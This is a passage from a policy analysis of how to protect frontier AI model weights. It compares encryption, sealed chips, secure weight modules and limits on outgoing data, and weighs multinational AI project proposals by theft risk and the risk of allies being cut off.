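Splitting the key protects the weights only until someone runs the model. Ordinary chips can't calculate with encrypted weights, so the governments have to unlock them first. If the site that runs the model has a 10% chance of theft, the total risk is 10.8%, nearly all of it from that site. The site's operator could also keep the unlocked weights, so the other governments would get only one chance to refuse. The coded locks on American bombs in Europe avoid this problem because a bomb can stay locked until someone uses it.

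*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes three ways to share control of the calculation itself:

- **Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted result, without unlocking anything.
- **Secure multi-party computation** gives each party pieces of the numbers. The parties calculate separately and exchange messages, so none of them sees the whole model.
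- **Model splitting** gives each party a different part of the weights, and all the parts have to work together to produce an answer.

The first two offer strong protection but need far more computation, which is why *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (2018) ruled them out for training large neural networks. Six years later, *Open Problems* still treated them as possibilities, and noted that people usually apply them to AI for privacy. If encryption made a model a thousand times slower, for example, an answer that now takes ten seconds would take almost three hours. A ministry might accept that for a few important questions, but not for everyday use.

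Model splitting adds little computation but gives weaker protection. A thief who steals four of five parts can try to train a replacement for the fifth, so security depends on how hard the fifth is to replace. Every party also has to keep its part running. If each of five parties is offline 1% of the time, independently of the others, the model is unavailable almost 5% of the time. Parties might also switch off their parts on purpose, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that shared control is worthless if they do so too often.

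*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a simpler variant as a speculative idea. A monitored central site would run one small part of the model, such as a single layer, and other data centres would run the rest. Nobody could use the model without the central site, provided its part was very difficult to reproduce. But whoever controlled the central site could cut everyone else off, much as with ordinary remote access.

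### Sealed chips

A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a chip that keeps data encrypted and hidden even from the machine's operator. A developer could use one to run its model in an ally's data centre in four steps:

1. The developer sends the weights in encrypted form.
2. The chip proves that it is genuine and is running approved software, a check known as attestation.
3. The developer sends the decryption key to the sealed area.
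4. The chip runs the model there and encrypts the answers before they leave.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) explains that a developer can use this method to run closed models on hardware it doesn't own while keeping control of the weights. A government could also check that its questions go straight into the sealed area, where the developer's staff can't read them, which would remove one objection to remote access.

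Chip makers and cloud companies, including Intel, AMD and Amazon, already offer this technology. Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to run models commercially with it. It is therefore much closer to practical use than calculating with encrypted weights.

But Gekker and colleagues warn that these environments were not built to withstand sustained attacks by the most capable adversaries. Even the most advanced installations rely on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights. There is also no common standard for checking attestations from different makers' chips, which would make it harder for governments to inspect one another's systems.

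The commercial chips' lack of protection against physical attack matters even more when an ally runs the data centre, because its government could take a chip to its own laboratory and spend months trying to open it. Sealed chips therefore protect better against a dishonest administrator than against the government itself. They are still useful when the government wouldn't try to steal the weights, because there might be an intruder or a disloyal engineer in the building.

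Better designs may help. Thiergart and colleagues point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the AI chip protects its own memory without relying on the main processor to be secure. They also suggest allowing only a fixed set of programs to run, after checking them separately and in combination for ways to leak the weights. An operator could restrict programs this way without the chip maker's help, though it would make the system more complicated to run.

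If the sealed area were secure enough, allies could extend threshold custody to a running model. The chip would receive the key only after three of the five governments approved, and would need their approval again every month. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes a related idea for training, in which the chips would start only after every party had approved the task, so each party would have a veto. Requiring only three of five approvals would be safer for day-to-day use, because no government could shut the model down alone.

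### Secure weight modules

Gekker and colleagues also propose a device specifically for protecting weights, called a secure weight module. It would store the model and do all its calculations inside one tamper-resistant box. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few fixed kinds of request. The weights would sit in write-once memory, separate from the questions and answers, with no path for copying them out. The box could erase the weights if someone tried to open it.

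Companies already use tamper-resistant boxes to protect encryption keys, but those boxes contain fairly simple circuits. A weight module would need the equivalent of a full AI chip. Gekker and colleagues cite leading firms' estimates that developing tamper resistance against the strongest states would take 18 months to four years, and they expect the complete module to be several years away. Firms that hope to do the work may be optimistic about the schedule.

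More than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society helped choose the priorities, ranking sealed chips fourth in importance and weight modules eighth. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI developers and governments, and the paper discloses that some of its recommendations could bring Irregular business. The services it lists for Irregular don't include weight modules, so this conflict of interest matters more for the paper's advice on testing and audits.

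With a finished module, an ally could run the model on its own classified network and have no practical way to copy it. If a thief stole the module, the ally would notice it was missing, and the thief would have one working copy of the model that he couldn't duplicate. He could still distil the model, though the module could make this harder by hiding the model's reasoning, adding noise to its answers or limiting how many questions it accepts. Each of these could also make the model less useful to the ally.

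The developer would also have to decide whether the box needs regular permission to keep working. If it needs a new code every month, a stolen box soon stops working, but whoever issues the codes can cut the ally off. If it needs no code, either the ally or a thief can keep using the model for as long as the hardware lasts.

### Limits on outgoing data

A shared site can limit how fast data leaves, whatever hardware it uses. The draft SL5 standard requires such a limit. Transferring a one-terabyte model (a trillion weights at one byte each) out of the site would take about 12 days at one megabyte a second and about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second.

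*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains why this protection doesn't depend on knowing the attacker's method. If only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network, however they got in. Text compresses much better than weights do, so a site can compress the text it sends and tighten the limit without giving users less text.

The more the allies use the model, the higher the limit on outgoing data has to be. Suppose 100,000 officials each request 20 answers a day, and each answer is 500 words, or about three kilobytes. That comes to six gigabytes a day. A link just large enough for this traffic would need 167 days to carry out a one-terabyte model, even if it carried nothing else. With a million officials, the link would have to be ten times faster, and a thief could copy the model out in 17 days.

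A thief could also compress the weights. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers compressing them to about one bit each, which would cut the time by a factor of eight, to three weeks with 100,000 officials or two days with a million. The compressed model would probably perform worse, but it might still be worth stealing.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest ways to send less data, such as removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers or combining many results into one before sending them. They also point out that the method works only if the model is much larger than the answers its users need. A site that produces long videos for thousands of people would need other protection. *Haiku to Opus* describes a stricter design, in which the strongest model gives only very short answers to a weaker model, which writes the full text for the user.

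Anthropic already limits its outgoing traffic. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends also checking that every message leaving the server is a response to an incoming request. This would stop a hacked server from sending data out on its own, though an attacker could still send requests and hide pieces of the weights in the responses.

The limit only covers the network connection, so it can't stop an employee from carrying out a disk. It also doesn't protect the allies from being cut off, and the host could use it to slow only one government's access. An agreement would therefore need to reserve part of the connection for each member.

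### A few sites that every member can inspect

The allies could keep the weights at two or three sites and let every member inspect them, much as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends for rivals. The paper considers this approach the most promising way to monitor a model, ahead of relying on controls built into AI chips around the world. It rates its feasibility as medium and estimates that it needs one to five years of development.

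The hard part is securing the sites against the country that runs them, whose government might order its staff to make a secret copy. *Mechanisms* suggests international cooperation on security and probably continuous monitoring. Allies could staff the sites jointly, so that no one could open a server or approve new software without someone from another country present.

It also advises building AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors don't see unrelated secrets. That advice would suit a civilian site, but a government might still want a model on its classified network, as at Los Alamos. The allies would then need a separate site for secret work, and the host would have to trust the inspectors there with other secrets as well as the weights.

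Placing sites in different countries also gives the members some protection against being cut off. If each host has an independent 10% chance of cutting the others off in a year, there is a 1% chance that two hosts both do so and a 0.1% chance that three do. But the chances could be higher, because a single dispute could lead several hosts to act together. An American developer might also have to follow a US government order to cut off access at every site it runs, in any country. Each host would therefore need the legal right and the staff to keep the model running without the developer.

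Even joint staff couldn't stop the host country's police from entering the building or turning off the electricity. The staff could quickly tell the other members, which would help if another site was ready to take over.

### Security against the fear of being cut off

The table uses invented numbers to compare the options for five allied governments that want to use an American model. Each organisation that runs the weights has a 2% chance of having them stolen in a year, and each host has a 10% chance of cutting off its allies. Every row includes the developer's own copy.

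| Arrangement | Chance of a theft | Chance that allies lose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Remote access to the developer's site | 2% | 10% |
| The developer's site and two allied sites | 5.9% | 0.1% |
| A copy for each of the five governments | 11.4% | Almost none, except for new versions |
| Remote access, with a locked spare that three of the five can open | 2% while locked | 0.09% |

The locked spare looks best on these figures. The allies would store an encrypted copy and unlock it only if the developer's country cut them off. They would lose the model only if that happened and at least three of them also failed to provide their shares. Unlocking the spare would make it a running copy and raise the chance of a theft to about 4%.

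The low risk of losing the model depends on the five governments deciding independently. A superpower that had just cut them off would probably press all of them to leave the spare locked. If the superpower had an even chance of persuading at least three, the chance of losing the model would be 5%. The developer worries instead that three governments might open the file early because they want their own copy.

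A spare copy also needs a site with idle chips and trained staff. Like any other copy, it would soon lose its value without regular updates from the developer.

Sealed chips or weight modules would make the spare copy safer, because the allies could run the model without being able to copy it. They might also bring back the risk of a cut-off, since chipmakers control much of the hardware and its software updates. Gekker and colleagues recommend deciding early who creates, holds and replaces the keys for such devices. If a single company holds all the keys, its government may be able to order it to shut the model down.

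How much a government benefits from protection against a cut-off depends on what it uses the model for. An office that uses it to summarise reports could manage with an open model for a few weeks. An agency that uses it to find flaws in the national power grid may need the newest version, because attackers may be using a model just as good. A spare copy that was months old would protect that agency poorly, so it would need the developer to keep cooperating.

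## What do proposals for multinational frontier AI say about who holds the weights?

Since 2023, researchers have published several plans for countries to build or run frontier models together. The plans explain at length who would pay, who would decide and why the members shouldn't depend on a few companies. Most say far less about where the finished weights would be and who could copy them, although that choice determines how many organisations a thief could target. The two oldest plans discuss theft, but the three newest, which all leave out the United States, barely mention it.

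### One laboratory for the whole world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single institution, open to any country, with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Members would ban training runs above about 10²⁴ calculations outside the institution and require cloud companies to enforce the ban.

The weights would stay in one facility without an internet connection, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Staff would work in separate groups, accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and risk prison if they leaked anything. *Taking control* (2023), a companion paper by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, adds regular tests for weaknesses. Member countries would at first receive the results of the research, such as medical discoveries, but not the models. They might later deploy general-purpose systems, but the plan doesn't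 specify whether they would run the weights themselves.

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that admitting many countries may conflict with security. They suggest that many states join the ban while only a few take part in the most sensitive research. They would also accept a network of fewer than ten laboratories, though this would somewhat weaken security and control.

One argument that a large project can keep a secret is that the US military hid the nature of the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946 while employing about 130,000 people. The military hid the bomb from the public, but Soviet intelligence had several spies at Los Alamos.

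A better reply to the theft objection is that the plan would remove most of the other targets. Suppose four companies each have an independent 10% chance a year of having a frontier model stolen. The chance of at least one theft a year is 34%. Replacing the companies with one laboratory that has a 2% chance would cut the risk to 2%. But if the ban failed and the companies carried on, the laboratory would be a fifth target and the risk would rise to 36%. The plan sets aside whether governments would agree to the ban.

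Later treaty drafts kept the idea of a central developer. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) describes two, one with a "Joint AI Safety Laboratory" for models above 10²³ calculations and the other with an international joint laboratory for models above a tolerable level of risk. The paper itself proposes that national AI safety institutes audit developers' models and information security, with the power to pause development if the risks are unacceptable. This would presumably leave the weights with the companies that trained them.

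### An American project with allied licensees

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by Haydn Belfield of the University of Cambridge, proposes a partnership led by the United States. The other members would be democratic allies such as Britain, Japan and Australia, and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Belfield excludes adversaries because of the risk of espionage. The computing clusters would be in the United States, and American national security agencies would secure them. Washington would probably consult its allies but not give them a vote.

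Belfield considers two ways to share the finished model. Members could use it remotely, which he thinks is safer, or the project could send the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each country. These companies and bodies could adapt the model and sell access to it in their own countries. Inspectors from an international agency would check that the licensees didn't pass on copies or train the model to do dangerous things.

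He compares the licensees to power stations that receive low-enriched uranium from a central plant. The comparison makes licensing look safer than it is. A thief would have to enrich the uranium further to make a bomb, while stolen weights are ready to run. Inspectors can also detect missing uranium by weighing it, but they can't detect copied weights this way because the original stays in place.

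Belfield ranks an allied project as less secure than a purely American one but more secure than one run by a company. In defence of including allies, he argues that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its Five Eyes partners and military technology through AUKUS, and that these allies have shown they can protect it. He acknowledges that the spy Klaus Fuchs "haunts" such arguments, but notes that several other atomic spies were American.

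He models the partnership on the F-35 programme, which gives partner countries different amounts of work and technology depending on how much they pay. Data on that aircraft leaked from a small Australian subcontractor that the governments in charge had hardly checked. A licence for model weights would therefore have to cover each licensee's suppliers as well as the licensee.

Belfield also expects that governments could steer the newest chips to the joint project until it absorbed the companies' frontier work, leaving perhaps one project instead of four. This could reduce the risk of theft by more than the licensed copies would add. If four companies, each with a 10% risk, were replaced by a joint project at 5% and four licensees at 2% each, the chance of at least one theft would fall from 34% to 12%. But he would let private companies be licensees. If the same four companies became the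 licensees and their security did not improve, the chance would be 38%.

Government involvement is supposed to prevent that. Belfield doubts that companies will adopt SL4 or SL5 on their own, because cramped, windowless rooms and intrusive vetting would drive staff away and slow research. American law also stops a company from excluding foreign citizens unless the government requires it to. But an allied project would struggle to let only Americans work near the weights, because the allies would be paying for a laboratory that their own scientists couldn't fully use.

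Where the weights go also affects how much power the allies have. Belfield expects them to influence Washington mainly by raising concerns or threatening to leave. A member that left could keep running the model only if it had a licensed copy, not just remote access. Allies would therefore have a reason to ask for copies even if remote access met all their practical needs.

### Projects without the United States

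*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that "bridge powers" build frontier models together. These are countries that have researchers, data and computing power, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. The project would have a few core facilities, fewer than the number of member states, and would also use computing power elsewhere.

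The founding members would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally, release them openly or combine these options. The proposal assumes licensing only as an illustration. Open release would leave nothing to steal, and central operation could keep the weights with one organisation. Licensing could give the weights to more organisations than there are member governments, because companies in member countries are meant to adapt the models for their own industries. Companies could do that through a remote service, but some would probably ask for the weights. If two companies in each of ten countries held copies, each with an independent 2% annual risk of theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 33%.

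Abecassis and colleagues compare their plan with buying access to closed models, using open ones, and backing a national company, judging each on competitiveness, sovereignty and cost, but not on the risk of theft. They adapted the comparison from a brief by Public AI (2025), which proposes an "Airbus for AI", an international public-private laboratory named after the European aircraft maker. They know that weights are a target for theft, but they mention the strong security around the best closed models only as a sign that governments may soon stop companies from releasing equally capable open ones.

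They could answer the theft objection by saying that the realistic alternative is several national projects, each with its own weights to protect. One well-guarded pooled model would be safer than five national ones, but only if members gave up their own frontier projects and few parties held the pooled model's weights, and the plan requires neither.

*Access is Not Safety*, written by Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey for the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University in Sweden, makes a similar case. It starts from the June 2026 cut-off, when the European Union's cybersecurity agency and NATO lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 ten days after receiving it on 2 June. It argues that even dependable access wouldn't be enough, because only a country that helps to train a model can influence how safe it is. A small founding group would start the project, with Sweden, for example, contributing low-carbon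 electricity and researchers, and others contributing more chips. Members would have guaranteed access to the models. The paper doesn't say who would hold the weights or how they would be protected.

The plan relies on distributed training, in which data centres in different countries work on the same model. In a common form of this technique, each data centre trains a full copy and regularly exchanges updates with the others, so every site has weights worth stealing before the model is finished.

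Distributed training also weakens one of the best defences, a strict limit on outgoing data. Sites exchanging a terabyte of updates every day would need a link more than 100 times as fast as one capped at 100 kilobytes a second. They could encrypt the updates and allow traffic only to one another, but it is unclear whether anyone can secure such long-distance links against the strongest states. The problem may not arise for some time. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey note that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest distributed training techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models.

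Who holds the weights also depends on who runs the data centres. Abecassis and colleagues want to pool existing and planned public supercomputers, including Germany's Jupiter. They praise a French-British collaboration in which each computing centre keeps full control of its own infrastructure. That arrangement protects each country's data, but it also gives each centre's administrators a chance to copy the model. A single project built this way could have as many holders of the weights as it has computing centres.

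### The $500 billion version

*The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates the cost of such a project. Leicht wrote it days after the June cut-off, partly as a plan and partly to show how unlikely any government is to carry it out. The core members would be the European Union, Canada and Australia. He would also invite Britain, Japan and South Korea, but doubts they would risk their relationship with Washington.

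The project would cost roughly $500 billion over four years. About $275 billion to $300 billion would pay for some 3 million AI chips and the data centres to house them. Another $65 billion would go on staff, and $80 billion on subsidies and payments to maintain support from voters and industry. The rest would buy existing AI companies, rent chips and supply electricity. Leicht describes the data centres as "somewhat secure" and sets aside no separate sum for protecting the weights. He expects members' national security authorities to protect the project but does not explain how.

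Host countries would share the computing, and some would get their own secure data centres for national security work. If those centres ran the model on isolated national networks, each would need a copy of the weights.

Leicht worries more about members leaving than about theft. The United States could tempt one of them away with data centre investments and exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, he would make members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure. A member that left would forfeit its investment, but it could still take a copy of the model weights from its own secure data centre.

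The staff are another risk. Leicht wants the project to hire mostly from the leading American laboratories, because researchers bring their former employers' methods with them, which he calls "somewhat legal" industrial espionage. Rivals could hire the project's researchers for the same reason. Most of the roughly 3,000 technical staff he proposes could do their jobs without permission to copy the weights. But if the 150 senior researchers had that permission, and each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance a year of stealing the weights, the chance that at least one of them would do so in a given year would be about 14%.

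He also suggests offering to run American AI agents on the project's own chips, so that American companies have a financial reason to sell the project access. The project would then be guarding an American developer's weights as well as its own, unless the chips could hide the American weights from the chips' operator.

Leicht would probably reply to the theft objection that his plan is for a world in which Washington withholds the best models, and having no model is the bigger danger. He could add that there would be little worth stealing at first, because he expects the project to take about two years to reach the frontier. Brookings doubts that any coalition of middle powers can match American spending. It cites forecasts that five American companies will invest more than $700 billion in 2026, while Leicht's budget averages $125 billion a year. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading,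 since those companies serve billions of customers and his project at first would not. Weak security would do little harm if the sceptics are right that the model would be second-rate, but if Leicht is right, it would be as attractive to thieves as the best American models.

### Can one government seize the model or switch it off?

The main argument for several sites is that no single government could then take the model away from the others. Under Belfield's plan, the United States could do so, because the clusters would be on its territory and its agencies would run their security. RUSI sees the June order as a sign of how much control Washington can exert over any AI laboratory. Abecassis and colleagues argue that members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold a model from everyone else. Leicht would spread the company's offices across several cities, partly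 to reduce the risk of relying on one jurisdiction.

Adding sites protects the members against losing the model but makes a seizure more likely, because each host could take the copy on its own soil and use it free of any agreed restrictions. Suppose each host government has an independent 1% chance a year of seizing its site. With one site, there is a 1% chance of a seizure, which would leave the other members without the model. With three sites, the chance that at least one host seizes a copy rises to about 3%, but the other members would be much less likely to lose access because they could use the remaining copies. Splitting the model so that no site had all of it would prevent a host from seizing a complete copy, but any host could then stop the model working.

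Spreading out the buildings also doesn't protect the project from orders to the organisation that runs them. In June, a letter to Anthropic was enough to shut down its models everywhere. A multinational project would need an operator that no single member could command in this way. CERN, the European physics laboratory that several of these plans cite as a precedent, is a treaty organisation, and Swiss authorities need its permission to enter its buildings. Leicht prefers something structured like a private company, because he thinks no other structure is known to produce frontier models. Unless the members gave such a company legal protection similar to CERN's, its home government could control it more easily.

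All the sites would also depend on American-designed chips. Washington couldn't easily switch off the chips already installed, but it could refuse to sell more to any member. Leicht proposes that members threaten to withhold what American chip companies need, such as Dutch chip-printing machines. He hopes Nvidia would then lobby for the project.

Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop the most powerful AI in American data centres by default. It advises middle powers to use the United States' need for their help in staying ahead of China as leverage. Allies can do this without building or holding anything themselves, so if it secured them dependable access, it would not add any holders of the weights.

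### The custody designs compared

The table sorts the plans by how many organisations would hold the weights. It uses invented figures for a project with five allied countries. Each organisation that runs the weights has an independent 2% chance a year of losing them, and each building adds 0.05 percentage points.

| Design | Plans that fit | Chance of a theft in a year | What one host government could do alone |
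|---|---|---|---|
| One site | Hausenloy and colleagues; Belfield's remote access option | 2.05% | Take the only copy and cut off everyone else |
| Five sites, one operator | Leicht; Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, if a joint body runs every site | 2.25% | Take a copy, but not stop the other sites |
| One developer and five licensed national copies | Belfield's licensing option; Abecassis and colleagues, if licences include the weights | 11.7% | Keep its copy, remove the safeguards or pass it on |

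The second row best balances the risk of theft against the fear of being cut off, but only if one organisation employs the administrators at every site. If a different national body ran each of the five sites, the chance of a theft would be 9.8%, almost as high as with licensed copies. Neither Abecassis and colleagues nor Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey specify who would run the machines, and national security agencies might insist on running the local secure centres in Leicht's plan. Governments paying for a data centre on their own territory will probably want their own people to run it.

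The third row assumes that every licensee is as secure as the developer. If one of the five had a 20% risk, the total would be about 28%. Belfield has the most developed answer to the problem of a less secure licensee. He would link the partnership to chip controls, requiring countries to meet international safeguards before they could import the most advanced chips. A government can keep using weights after its allies stop sending new versions, but it will eventually need new chips to run them. Chip controls would therefore give the group some influence over a careless licensee even after it had the weights, though they couldn't undo a theft.

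### Plans to stop such models instead

Some researchers don't want anyone to hold these weights, because they don't want anyone to train the models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a limit that some models already exceed. Any group of more than 16 advanced chips, together worth about $500,000, would have to be in a monitored facility.

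Scher and colleagues reject moving the work to a joint project now, because they think nobody knows how to make such systems safe, whoever runs them. They mention a globally monitored development project only as one possible condition for lifting the ban.

Their treaty would prevent the theft of future models by stopping them from being built. But people could go on using existing models, so those weights would still need guarding. Inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips, and the proposal acknowledges that verification could leak sensitive information. In effect, the treaty would add foreign insiders at sites that now have none.

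Another draft agreement would let middle powers begin without either superpower. It would take effect once its members had at least 20% of both the world's economic output and its population. Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software, and impose sanctions, up to complete economic isolation, on countries that continued dangerous research. Many of the countries that would have to lead this effort are the ones Abecassis and colleagues want to build a frontier model, and they could hardly do both.

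A multinational frontier project would break the limits in Scher and colleagues' draft. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, states could carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities developing superintelligence if other methods failed. Spreading a project across several countries would protect its members from a single government that wanted to switch it off, but would also make it harder to shut down if its model turned out to be dangerous.
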